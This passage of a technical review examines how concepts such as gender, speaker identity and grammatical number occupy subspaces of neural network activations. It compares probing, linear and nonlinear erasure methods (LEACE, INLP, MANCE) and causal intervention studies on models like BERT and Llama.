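With the subspace kept at 40 dimensions, using 29 times as many speakers improved every measure, but a probe could still identify two in five speakers after the subspace was deleted. Increasing the subspace from 40 to 700 dimensions reduced this leakage from 39.7% to 3.7%, close to the baseline. But purity fell from 89.0% to 13.9%, so the larger subspace also contained most of the phone information.

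Whether it matters that the subspace has 500 dimensions depends on its use. Someone who wants to anonymise speech could reasonably delete them all. In the 268 dimensions that remain, speaker identification is only 6.9% accurate, while phone accuracy is 82.9%, compared with 87.8% in the full space. Having fewer dimensions doesn't fully explain the low speaker accuracy, which was slightly higher, at 7.5%, even in a random 40-dimensional subspace. But the subspace is of little help to someone who wants to know where HuBERT represents speakers, because it fills two thirds of the space and phone accuracy within it is 69.8%.

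The low leakage at 700 dimensions is less impressive because only 68 dimensions remain, and phone accuracy from those is 63.4%, not much better than the 57.7% from 40 random dimensions. Naowarat and colleagues didn't report results for random subspaces of 100 dimensions or more, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in purity comes from size alone.

They conclude that no one can fully remove linear speaker information without harming phone recognition, and they expect a similar problem with other open sets, such as faces and the world's languages. The experiment supports the conclusion about speakers for HuBERT's 11th layer and the speakers they used. It doesn't rule out that an eraser could succeed by explicitly protecting phone information, as SPLINCE does for a chosen task.

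### A distribution over concept vectors

Probe directions also change from one sample to another, even with a fixed set of labels. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe that the vector a linear classifier finds for a concept varies with both the data and the training, which makes it less reliable in use. Instead of fitting one vector to the whole training set, their *Gaussian Concept Subspace* method uses linear probes to build a Gaussian distribution over concept vectors. They tested it on language models of several sizes and architectures, and used it to steer the emotion of generated text. They report that its vectors have the potential to balance steering strength against fluency.

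Averaging over many probes is a sensible response to unstable directions, but the spread of those probes doesn't measure the concept's dimension. With two labels, the true difference in means lies along a single line, yet mean-difference vectors estimated from different samples scatter in every direction that the activations vary in. The scatter shrinks as the samples grow. A "subspace" in this sense reflects uncertainty about a direction, whereas the speaker experiment is about how many directions are needed when all of them are known fairly well.

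### A test that would settle the dimension

A concept's dimension depends on the labels, the population, the type of classifier and how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. After fixing these, researchers could estimate subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and more dimensions from one sample, then measure retention and leakage on another, using random subspaces of the same dimensions for comparison. The concept's dimension would be that of the smallest subspace that comes close enough to the best case on both measures. Repeating the test with larger samples would show whether the result is stable.

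According to the theory, erasing gender for a single population requires deleting one dimension. It is still an open question whether the same direction works for other data, such as biographies from another country. Fitting an eraser on biographies from several countries and testing it on a country left out of the fitting would answer this better than using a larger sample from the same web archive.

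For speakers, the test would have to increase the number of people as well as the number of recordings. If the number of dimensions needed to reach, say, 7% leakage levelled off as training speakers were added, that number would be a good estimate of how many dimensions speaker identity takes up in HuBERT. Naowarat and colleagues tried only two speaker counts, and used more than 40 dimensions with only one of them. The 500 dimensions in their table could therefore be due to the model or to having only 1,172 training speakers.

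## What linear tests cannot show

Almost every test so far has relied on linear classifiers, whose successes and failures can both mislead. Linear probes can succeed even on untrained networks, and a nonlinear classifier can still predict a concept from vectors that linearly guard it, where linear classifiers fail.

### Reading a concept from random features

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that almost any smooth variable is linearly readable from a large enough set of features, even random ones. A *random feature* is a fixed nonlinear function of the input with randomly chosen settings, such as cos(w · x + b) with random w and b. Suppose the variable z(x) equals a weighted average over all possible features of this kind:

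z(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

Here ω stands for a feature's settings, ψ_ω(x) for its value and β(ω) for its weight. A layer with d random features contains a random sample of them, so a linear probe can use the sample average:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ_i β(ω_i) ψ_ω_i(x)

If none of the d features is larger than K and the average squared weight is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, even when only the probe is trained. Doubling the number of features halves this bound, and smoother variables have a lower bound because they need smaller weights.

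In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two hidden variables at random from a square, passed them through 256 random cosines, and fed the results into a small neural network. They measured how well a linear probe could recover the two variables from the network's activations, using R², the share of variance that a prediction explains. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. In untrained networks, R² was close to 1 once the width reached about 100, so above that width the probe's score couldn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

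Control tasks don't address this problem, because they check whether the probe has memorised its answers, and here the probe works on new inputs. Requiring a small subspace doesn't help either, since a linear probe for a two-label concept always uses a single direction. Concept erasure has the same problem. LEACE's theorem holds for any set of vectors, so LEACE would also find a direction to delete in an untrained network.

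### Three diagnostics

A probe could read both kinds of network in the simulation, but their activations were arranged differently. Kutluozen and colleagues trained some networks with *weight decay*, which penalises large weights. The activations of these networks formed an almost flat copy of the square, and two principal components accounted for 99.6% of the variance. In the untrained networks, the activations formed a surface that also curved in directions the probe ignored. The researchers propose three diagnostics to detect this difference.

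*Reverse predictivity* predicts the activations linearly from the variables, instead of the other way round, and reports the R². Suppose two of a layer's activations equal the hidden variables and 98 others are unrelated to them, all with the same variance. A forward probe has an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is only 2/100, or 0.02. At a width of 1,024, the simulated networks all had a forward R² of 1, but their reverse R² differed:

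| Network | Reverse R² |
|---|---|
| Untrained | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 0.99 |

Kutluozen and colleagues had expected weight decay to matter because a network needs large weights to read a variable from a direction with little variance. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favors networks in which the variables account for more of the variance.

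The reverse R² is also limited, because two variables can explain no more variance than the top two principal components. The score is therefore also reported as a share of this maximum.

*Spectral concentration* measures how well the variables linearly explain the leading principal components. For r independent variables, it is the average fraction of variance they explain in each of the top r components, after these are rescaled to equal variance. Untrained networks scored 0.71 at a width of 1,024, compared with nearly 1 for trained ones, so this diagnostic distinguishes trained from untrained networks less clearly when they are wide.

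A test of *out-of-distribution generalisation* checks whether a probe still works on data unlike its training data. In the simulation, the researchers trained the probe on points near the centre of the square and tested it on points farther out. Untrained networks did worse than trained ones at small widths but nearly matched them at large widths.

### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues next generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and western. Each scene contained four people and two animals, and the probes had to predict 12 numbers that gave their positions. Each cell in the table shows the number for the pretrained model first, then the number for an untrained copy. DINOv3 models learn from unlabelled images, and CLIP learns from images with captions.

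| Model | Dimensions | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 384 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 768 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 1,024 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 768 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

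The forward R² of the untrained DINOv3 models rises with their size, as the random-features argument predicts, but stays below that of the pretrained models. Training therefore still makes a clear difference to the probe's score at these sizes. On the reverse test, pretrained models score at least seven times as high as untrained ones, but the positions reach only 26% to 38% of the ceiling. On celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained models reach 28% to 36% of the ceiling and untrained ones 7% to 11%.

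High scores on these diagnostics don't show that a network has learned anything. On 3D Shapes, a data set of single objects against plain backgrounds, the trained and untrained versions of DINOv3-B/16 both had a forward R² of 0.96, but the reverse R² was 0.67 for the untrained version and 0.11 for the trained one. The raw pixels scored 0.84. Position, scale and colour account for much of the variation in such simple images, so a network that barely changes its input can score well.

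Kutluozen and colleagues caution that low scores rule out only what they call a *linear world model*, in which the chosen variables account for most of the variance in the activations. A variable will also score low if it follows a curve through the representation space, or if it is the only variable encoded in a low-variance direction. Suppose gender were encoded in one of 768 independent activations, which encoded nothing else and had a variance of 1. If one other activation had a variance of 100 and the rest had a variance of 1, gender would reach only 1% of its ceiling, even though its subspace would have perfect containment and disentanglement.

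The diagnostics therefore measure how prominent a concept is, not where it lies. For the decodability view, the more useful check is to compare the network with an untrained copy of itself. If a probe does just as well on the copy, its accuracy isn't evidence that training produced the subspace.

### Equal means and different variances

Linear tests can also miss information. Suppose an activation is Gaussian with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 in class A and 3 in class B. The means are equal, so the activation linearly guards the class. But values far from zero are more likely to come from class B, so the rule "B if the activation is above 1.57 or below −1.57" is right 74.2% of the time when the classes are equally common.

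Small differences in variance add up over many activations. Suppose 768 independent activations all have a variance of 1 in class A and 1.1 in class B. The best rule for any single activation is right only 51.2% of the time, but a classifier that sums the squares of all 768 is right about 82% of the time.

The square of an activation is a smooth function, so a linear probe can approximate it if the activations first pass through a wide enough layer of random features. A concept that LEACE has hidden from linear probes at one layer can therefore become linearly readable at the next.

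### Two linear classifiers in a row

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* shows that linear classifiers alone can recover a linearly guarded two-label concept when a second classifier uses the predictions of the first. Suppose women's vectors are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with equal numbers at each point. Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the vectors linearly guard gender.

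Now suppose a classifier has four classes, with these weights:

| Class | Weights | Who gets this prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | Women at (1, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | Men at (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | Women at (−1, −1) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | Men at (1, −1) |

The four scores are weighted sums of the activations, so each has the same average for women and men. But picking the class with the highest score is nonlinear. A second classifier given only the predicted class can always predict gender correctly by mapping classes 1 and 3 to "woman" and classes 2 and 4 to "man".

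The general theorem applies when flat boundaries divide the space into regions and everyone in a region has the same label. There is then a classifier, with one class per region, that reveals the concept almost completely. The theorem doesn't show that an ordinary profession classifier would do this, but 28 classes would be plenty for it.

The paper proves that the predictions of a first classifier with only two classes can't leak the concept if the vectors are guarded against hard cut-offs. Guessing the concept from such a prediction amounts to using a cut-off on a single weighted sum, which this guardedness makes useless. But equal means don't guarantee this kind of guardedness, as the earlier example with six people on a line showed.

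### Erasing along the manifold

Nonlinear erasers try to remove the information that LEACE leaves behind. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the hypothesis that real activations lie near a curved surface, or *manifold*, with fewer dimensions than the whole space. They expect an edit that moves vectors along this surface to do less damage to other concepts. Their method repeats these steps 60 times:

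1. Train a nonlinear classifier to predict the concept (retraining it only every eighth round).
2. For each vector, compute the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest.
3. Find the nearest unedited vectors and the main directions in which they vary, and keep only the part of the classifier's direction that lies within these.
4. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving the vector by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

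A version called MANCE++ first applies LEACE, then deletes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each of the 39 combinations, they also measured accuracy on another concept, such as profession, and set limits on how far it could fall. The table shows by how many percentage points a new nonlinear probe beat the majority-class baseline. Brackets give the number of combinations that stayed within the limit.

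| Method | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| LEACE and two variance directions | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

The constraint helps, since the version without it leaks more and exceeds the limits more often. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy, but gender was harder to erase because it is correlated with profession. MANCE++ brought the gender probe to within half a point of the baseline in 3 of the 13 models under the stricter limit and 12 under the looser one.

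The score of 0.0 probably makes the erasure look somewhat better than it was. Avitan and colleagues measured every round on the test data and reported the round that came closest to the baseline. With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1 point, so some rounds will come close to the baseline by chance. Their probe was also fairly small, with 128 hidden units. They state that the results depend on this fixed way of probing and don't guarantee that the concept can't be recovered.

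### Erasing with an autoencoder

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) comes closer to a guarantee. It uses an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which the first compresses a vector into a code and the second reconstructs the vector from that code. Here the second network also receives the concept label, which already supplies the person's gender, so the code doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on statistical dependence between the code and the label.

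If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict the concept from the code. The paper also proves that the code then keeps as much information about the original vector as any independent code could. But the proof assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of the concept, which isn't true of gender and profession. It also doesn't show that training will achieve perfect reconstruction or independence.

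The researchers tested the codes with several families of nonlinear probe. Besides the biographies, they used two sets of tweets, where the concept was race, inferred from dialect. The tasks were to predict whether a tweet mentions another user and to predict its sentiment. All results are for BERT vectors, and each cell gives accuracy on the concept, then on the task.

| Probe | Biographies | Tweets: mentions | Tweets: sentiment |
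|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with four layers | 55.6% / 73.3% | 52.9% / 69.1% | 64.1% / 67.2% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 54.3% / 75.4% | 56.0% / 70.7% | 63.8% / 65.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% / 74.8% | 57.3% / 70.3% | 62.4% / 62.1% |
| Majority-class baseline for the concept | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

Most of the concept scores are within about 3 points of the baseline. The exceptions are 56.0% and 57.3% on the mentions data. The neural network scored much lower there, so it helps to try more than one family of classifiers. Erasure was also weaker on vectors from LLaMA-3.2-1B, where a probe still predicted gender with about 63% accuracy.

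The edit moderately reduced accuracy at predicting profession. A nonlinear probe scored 80.5% on the original BERT vectors and roughly 5 to 7 points lower on the edited ones. In the earlier LEACE experiment, accuracy on profession fell by only 2 points, although the probes were different. With Obliviator, a nonlinear eraser from 2025, accuracy on profession was only 56% to 61% at a similar level of gender leakage. The comparison didn't include MANCE.

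The researchers also tested, without a probe, whether the codes were independent of the labels. They measured the dependence between the two, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see how much would arise by chance. With 1,000 tweets per sample, they found no significant dependence in any of the 20 samples from the mentions data or the 20 from the sentiment data. With 5,000, they found it in 13 mentions samples and 10 sentiment samples, when chance alone would produce about one in each set. The codes therefore still contain some information about race, but detecting it takes thousands of examples.

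### Whether the concept still has a subspace

MANCE moves each vector in a direction specific to that vector, and the autoencoder replaces the vector with a code, so neither of these nonlinear erasers identifies a concept subspace. This leaves open whether a concept has a subspace when nonlinear information is included.

Some concepts clearly aren't confined to a small subspace. In the example with 768 activations, the variance is 10% larger for class B in every direction, so the classes still differ unless the whole space is deleted. But dividing each vector by its length would hide the class completely, because the two classes differ only in how long their vectors tend to be.

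In the example with four clusters, there are two smallest subspaces to delete, whereas for linear predictors there was exactly one. Deleting the horizontal axis hides gender from every classifier, because women and men are then both split equally between heights of 1 and −1. Deleting the vertical axis works equally well. But neither axis by itself contains any information about gender, since a classifier needs both to predict it, so both subspaces have the worst possible retention.

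However, a linear subspace can contain nonlinear information. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the single activation is a concept subspace if the other activations are unrelated to the class, but only a nonlinear probe can detect the information in it. One could therefore keep the idea of a concept subspace and measure containment with nonlinear probes, which the framework of Naowarat and colleagues allows.

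The evidence so far doesn't favour a small subspace of this kind for gender. In Avitan and colleagues' experiments, deleting the two variance directions after LEACE halved the average leakage but left gender 14.8 points above the baseline. Deleting more such directions didn't reduce the leakage further and began to harm the other concepts. A nonlinear classifier could also recover gender from GloVe vectors after INLP. These methods chose directions from variances or linear probes, so a search aimed directly at defeating nonlinear probes might still find a better subspace.

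For now, "the gender subspace" has a precise meaning only for a stated family of classifiers. LEACE determines which direction to delete for linear predictors, even if nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender from the edited vectors. How much this remaining information matters depends on what receives the vectors, because a linear regression can't use it but a later layer of the same network might.

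## Whether the network uses the subspace

A subspace can pass both a probing test and an erasure test without affecting the network's output, because researchers train the probes themselves and neither test involves the later layers. Suppose a network sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Its activations might also reveal whether a review uses British or American spelling, because the spelling was in the input. An eraser could then hide the spelling from linear probes without changing how the network sorts any review.

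Researchers test whether the network uses the subspace by editing the activations at some layer, running the remaining layers on the result and comparing the new output with the original. They can delete the concept or change its value, for example by changing the encoded number of a subject from singular to plural.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test based on deletion:

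1. Use INLP to delete a concept from the activations at one layer.
2. Run the remaining layers on the edited activations.
3. Measure how much worse the network's predictions become.
4. Repeat with the same number of random directions deleted, as a control.

If removing part-of-speech information makes BERT much worse at predicting words, but removing random directions does not, BERT probably uses that information. This test assumes that the change in behaviour measures how useful the removed information was, an assumption *Amnesic Probing* states explicitly.

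When Elazar and colleagues applied the test to several properties in BERT, they found that a probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to BERT's predictions. Probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network uses a property. The size of each effect is less certain, because INLP can delete many directions that have little to do with the concept. A small effect also doesn't establish that the network ignores the concept, since later layers may still use nonlinear information that INLP leaves behind.

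Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech labels, editing one layer at a time. INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, but a classifier could still predict part of speech better than the majority-class baseline. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP damaged the model most at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, although linear probes for it do best at earlier layers.

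LEACE's result is more credible than INLP's because its edit is much smaller. The random control deleted only 18 dimensions, so it can't show how much of INLP's damage would come from deleting any 360 dimensions. The peak at layer 11 may also partly reflect where BERT can no longer recover part of speech. After an early edit, many of BERT's 12 layers remain that could turn leftover nonlinear information back into a linear form, but after an edit at layer 11, almost none remain.

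### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Deleting the concept at every layer prevents this kind of recovery, at least for linear information. Belrose and colleagues call this *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE at the first layer, edit the activations there, compute the second layer's activations from the edited ones, and repeat through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the original network wouldn't work, because each edit changes the activations in later layers.

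They tested this on LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models from 2023. They used about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to measure the loss. The loss is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. The last row is for a model that ignores context and predicts each token only from how common it is.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
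|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions deleted | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL (covariance removal) | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* presents this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The direction of the effect is convincing, since deleting random directions did almost nothing, but that control is weak. LLaMA 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random subspace with fewer than 20 dimensions contains less than half a percent of their variance on average. The part-of-speech directions probably contain much more, because the average activations for nouns, verbs and punctuation differ along them. A fairer control would delete random directions with the same total variance as the part-of-speech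 directions.

The last row gives another reason for caution. A model that used only token frequencies, with no information about the context, could achieve a loss of 2.90 on LLaMA's data, yet SAL raises the loss of LLaMA 7B to 3.24. Missing information can't explain the excess, so the edit must also produce activations that the later layers handle badly. LEACE also raises the loss above the frequency-only level in three of the four Pythia models.

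### Why two equivalent erasers have different effects

At a single layer, a newly trained linear probe can recover the same information after LEACE as after SAL, but LEACE raises the loss of LLaMA 7B by 1.04 bits and SAL raises it by 2.55 bits. The difference comes from the later layers, whose weights stay fixed.

In the earlier example, two activations have class means of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a correlation of 0.8 within each class. A later layer might compute the best linear readout of the concept, x₁ − 0.8x₂. Before erasure, this score averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each class. LEACE replaces x₁ with 0.8x₂, so the score becomes 0 for every input. SAL replaces x₁ with 0, so the score becomes −0.8x₂. That score is unrelated to the class but still varies between inputs, and for about a fifth of them it is farther from zero than the original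 class averages.

After SAL, the later layer therefore responds to noise as if it were strong evidence for one class or the other. A new probe would learn to ignore this noise, but the later layer is frozen and keeps using it. If every layer is edited, these errors can accumulate.

The version of SAL in this experiment also lacked a constant term. If the average activation along a deleted direction is 5, LEACE keeps that average, while this version of SAL sets it to 0, which shifts the data by 5. A new probe can correct for the shift by adjusting its own constant, but a frozen layer can't. Since SAL differs from LEACE in both respects, the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

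Belrose and colleagues conclude that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. An experiment with LEACE alone could also overestimate it, because even LEACE's smaller edit can produce activation vectors unlike those that normally occur in the network. They also call for tests on much narrower concepts. Part of speech affects almost every word a model predicts, so it is hard to tell the specific effect of erasing it from general damage to the model.

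More recently, deleting the subspace also changed model behaviour in the 2026 arithmetic study and in Holstege and colleagues' edits to Llama models. The Llama result is more informative about whether the network uses the subspace because the experiment measured one specific behaviour, the choice between "he" and "she".

### Changing the value of a concept

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that deletion is the wrong kind of edit for studying whether a network uses a concept. Their example is a sentence like "The boy with the keys [blank] the door", where BERT has to prefer "locks" to "lock". Changing the subject's number corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys", but deleting the number doesn't correspond to any English sentence, since every subject is either singular or plural. They call edits that change a concept's value *counterfactual*.

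They propose two measures, both based on probes trained on unedited activations. *Completeness* is how close the probe's probabilities come to the intended ones. If an edit should make the subject plural, the probe should give plural a probability of 1. If it should delete number, the probe should give each value ½. Let p be the probabilities after the edit and q the intended ones, and define the distance between them as

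δ(p, q) = ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|

Completeness is 1 − δ for a change of value. For deletion it is 1 − δ k/(k − 1), where k is the number of values, so that it can also range from 0 to 1. For example, if the values are singular and plural and the probe still gives singular a probability of 0.9 after deletion, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2.

*Selectivity* here measures how little the edit changes a probe's probabilities for another property, in this case the number of the distracting noun "keys". (It is unrelated to control tasks.) The edit's *reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either one is low.

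Canby and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia and split them so that the edits and the measuring probes never shared training data. They also balanced the probes' data so that the numbers of the two nouns were independent. The table shows each method's most reliable setting at BERT's last layer:

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear change | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
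| FGSM | Nonlinear change | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear change | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear change | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each vector to the other side of their boundaries instead of deleting the classifiers' directions. The three nonlinear methods shift the vector, within a fixed limit, to make a nonlinear probe predict the other value. These methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable at nearly every layer.

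The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the best evidence for Canby and colleagues' view, because the two methods differ only in the type of edit. But low completeness after deletion doesn't show that information about number remains. In the example with two activations, SAL leaves only x₂, which has the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier can beat chance. The best probe fitted before the edit would still make confident predictions based on −0.8x₂, so SAL's completeness would be only about 0.23. LEACE leaves the same information, but its completeness would be 1. Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE, so their results don't rule out all forms of deletion.

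They suspect that their probes do badly on deleted concepts because the probes were never trained on vectors with concepts removed. If so, completeness would be a poor measure of privacy, because an attacker can train a new probe. It is more relevant to amnesic probing, because the network's later layers, like the original probes, are fixed and were trained only on ordinary activations.

Edits with higher reliability also tended to change BERT's behaviour more. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, but with most settings of AlterRep it almost always chose the opposite form. This pattern is partly due to the edits' different goals. Perfectly changing the number should bring accuracy close to 0%, while perfectly deleting it should bring accuracy only to about 50%, because BERT would then choose at random.

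### Editing through the model's own output

A method like AlterRep still depends on a trained probe, whose direction may differ from the one the model uses. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid this by taking the direction from the model's own output step. To change "The key is" to "The key are", their method, HDMI, increases the score of "are" minus the score of "is". At the last layer, each score is a weighted sum of the activations h, so the best direction is the difference between the two weight vectors:

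h′ = h + α (u_are − u_is)

The method repeats this step several times, and α sets the size of each step. At earlier layers, it computes the direction by tracing how a small change in the activations would affect the two scores.

Khorasani and colleagues adopted Canby and colleagues' measures and applied them to newer models. These are the reliability scores on the same kind of Wikipedia sentences:

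| Method | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.42 | 0.61 |

AlterRep therefore beats the nonlinear methods again in Llama 3, but not in the much smaller Pythia model. Khorasani and colleagues didn't include any deletion methods, so they didn't retest the claim that changing a concept works better than deleting it. HDMI also didn't score highest on every test. On sentences with a displaced subject, it scored 0.63 in Llama 3, while FGSM scored 0.96.

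HDMI's edits at the last layer changed the verb, and they usually also changed the prediction of a separately trained probe for the subject's number (completeness was 0.94 in Llama 3). The probe result is more informative than the change in the verb, which is not evidence of a concept subspace by itself because the same formula also gives a direction for changing "is" to an unrelated word. But the model has almost finished choosing the verb by the last layer, so the probe may be detecting the number of the coming verb rather than the subject's.

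### Swapping in a value from another input

Another way to avoid unnatural edits is to copy the concept's component from a real input, which is called an *interchange intervention*. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare methods of finding subspaces in Llama 2 7B. Suppose the model is completing "Paris is in the continent of". If a subspace represents continents, replacing the component in that subspace with the one from a sentence about Tokyo should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement shouldn't affect the answer to "People in Paris speak".

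The *cause* score is how often the target attribute changes to the new value, and the *isolation* score is how often other attributes keep their old values. The overall score is the average of the two. The data cover five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, language and time zone. Huang and colleagues tested each subspace on entities it hadn't been fitted to and, separately, on new prompts:

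| How the subspace was chosen | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the entire activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe (RLACE's objective) | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Train on the effects of swaps (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, also trained for isolation (MDAS) | 60.1% | 65.6% |

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) adjusts the subspace until swapping its contents produces the intended outputs. A variant, MDAS, also penalises changes to other attributes.

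An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would never change the target attribute and would preserve all the others. The adversarial probe did about as poorly, scoring 48.8% and 50.9%. The subspace whose deletion best hides an attribute from linear probes doesn't seem to be a good one for controlling that attribute. DAS and MDAS have an advantage because their training resembles the test, but their scores on new cities and prompts show that they didn't just memorise the training examples.

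Some of the adversarial probe's disadvantage may come from using an orthogonal projection for the swap. In the example with two activations, an orthogonal swap along the mean difference replaces x₁ with the value from the other input and leaves x₂ alone. But x₁ also contains noise that x₂ normally cancels, and the copied noise doesn't match x₂, so the frozen readout x₁ − 0.8x₂ gives the new class only 78.3% of the time. A swap with LEACE's oblique projection changes x₁ so that the readout's score exactly equals its score on the other input, which raises this to 95.2%. The comparison in *RAVEL* didn't include LEACE, so it isn't known whether this would help in Llama 2.

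The experiments also suggest that some attributes can't be fully separated. Intervening on a subspace for country also changed language, and intervening on one for latitude also changed longitude, even when MDAS trained the subspaces to isolate one attribute. Huang and colleagues found the same difficult pairs with all five supervised methods. This makes it more likely that the overlap comes from the model rather than the method, though the methods shared the same cities and prompts.

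### A definition of the causal subspace

These methods all start with a subspace and test its effects. Guerner and colleagues instead ask what the correct subspace would be if a model did use one. They begin with a case where ordinary erasure gives the wrong answer. In their two-dimensional picture, one coordinate encodes number and the other encodes the verb, and the model produces only "goes" (70% of the time) and "walk" (30%). Because "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural, number can still be read perfectly from the verb coordinate after the number coordinate is deleted. Erasure would have to delete both coordinates to hide number completely, although deleting the number coordinate should be enough.

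They solve this by measuring the information after breaking this correlation. They keep the part of an activation vector outside the proposed subspace and combine it with the parts inside it from many other contexts. In the example, the outside part from a context calling for "walk" would be combined with a singular inside part 70% of the time, and the network would produce "walks". The verb would then carry no information about the number, so deleting the number coordinate alone would count as perfect erasure.

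This calculation assumes that the parts of a vector inside and outside the subspace are statistically independent. Guerner and colleagues say this is probably never true in practice, but they assume it deliberately to define a measure that the right subspace would optimise. As a result, many of the combined vectors would never occur in the model, so the measure may depend on how the model responds to unfamiliar activations.

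For grammatical concepts, the subspaces from LEACE got these scores, where 1 is ideal:

| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Grammatical gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

A single direction accounts for much, but not all, of the number information that these models use. Guerner and colleagues couldn't search for a subspace that does better on their own measure, because that would take too much computation. The shortfall might therefore come from LEACE, from nonlinear encoding or from the models themselves.

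They also changed a concept's value by replacing the part inside the subspace with parts from contexts that had the desired value. For verb number, this made both models choose the requested form almost as often as they had originally chosen the correct one. The method failed for French gender, where accuracy was even lower than after erasure. They attribute the failure to the French model, which was smaller and trained on less data.

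The CEBaB benchmark contains restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change the opinion on one aspect, such as the food. Researchers can therefore compare the effect of editing the subspace with the effect of a real change in the input. For ratings on a five-point scale, the error in the direction of the predicted effect in BERT was 0.77 when LEACE erased the concept, and 0.58 when Guerner and colleagues used the same subspace to change the concept's value. In GPT-2, the two errors were almost the same, at 1.00 and 0.99. This supports Canby and colleagues' preference for changing a concept over deleting it, though only in some models.

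### How these scores relate to the four measures

Naowarat and colleagues' four measures all use newly trained probes. The studies of use have similar measures, but they rely on fixed probes or on the model's own outputs:

| Measured with new probes | Canby and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Guerner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | None | Cause | Encapsulation |
| Leakage | Completeness | Cause | Erasure |
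| Purity | None | Isolation | Containment |
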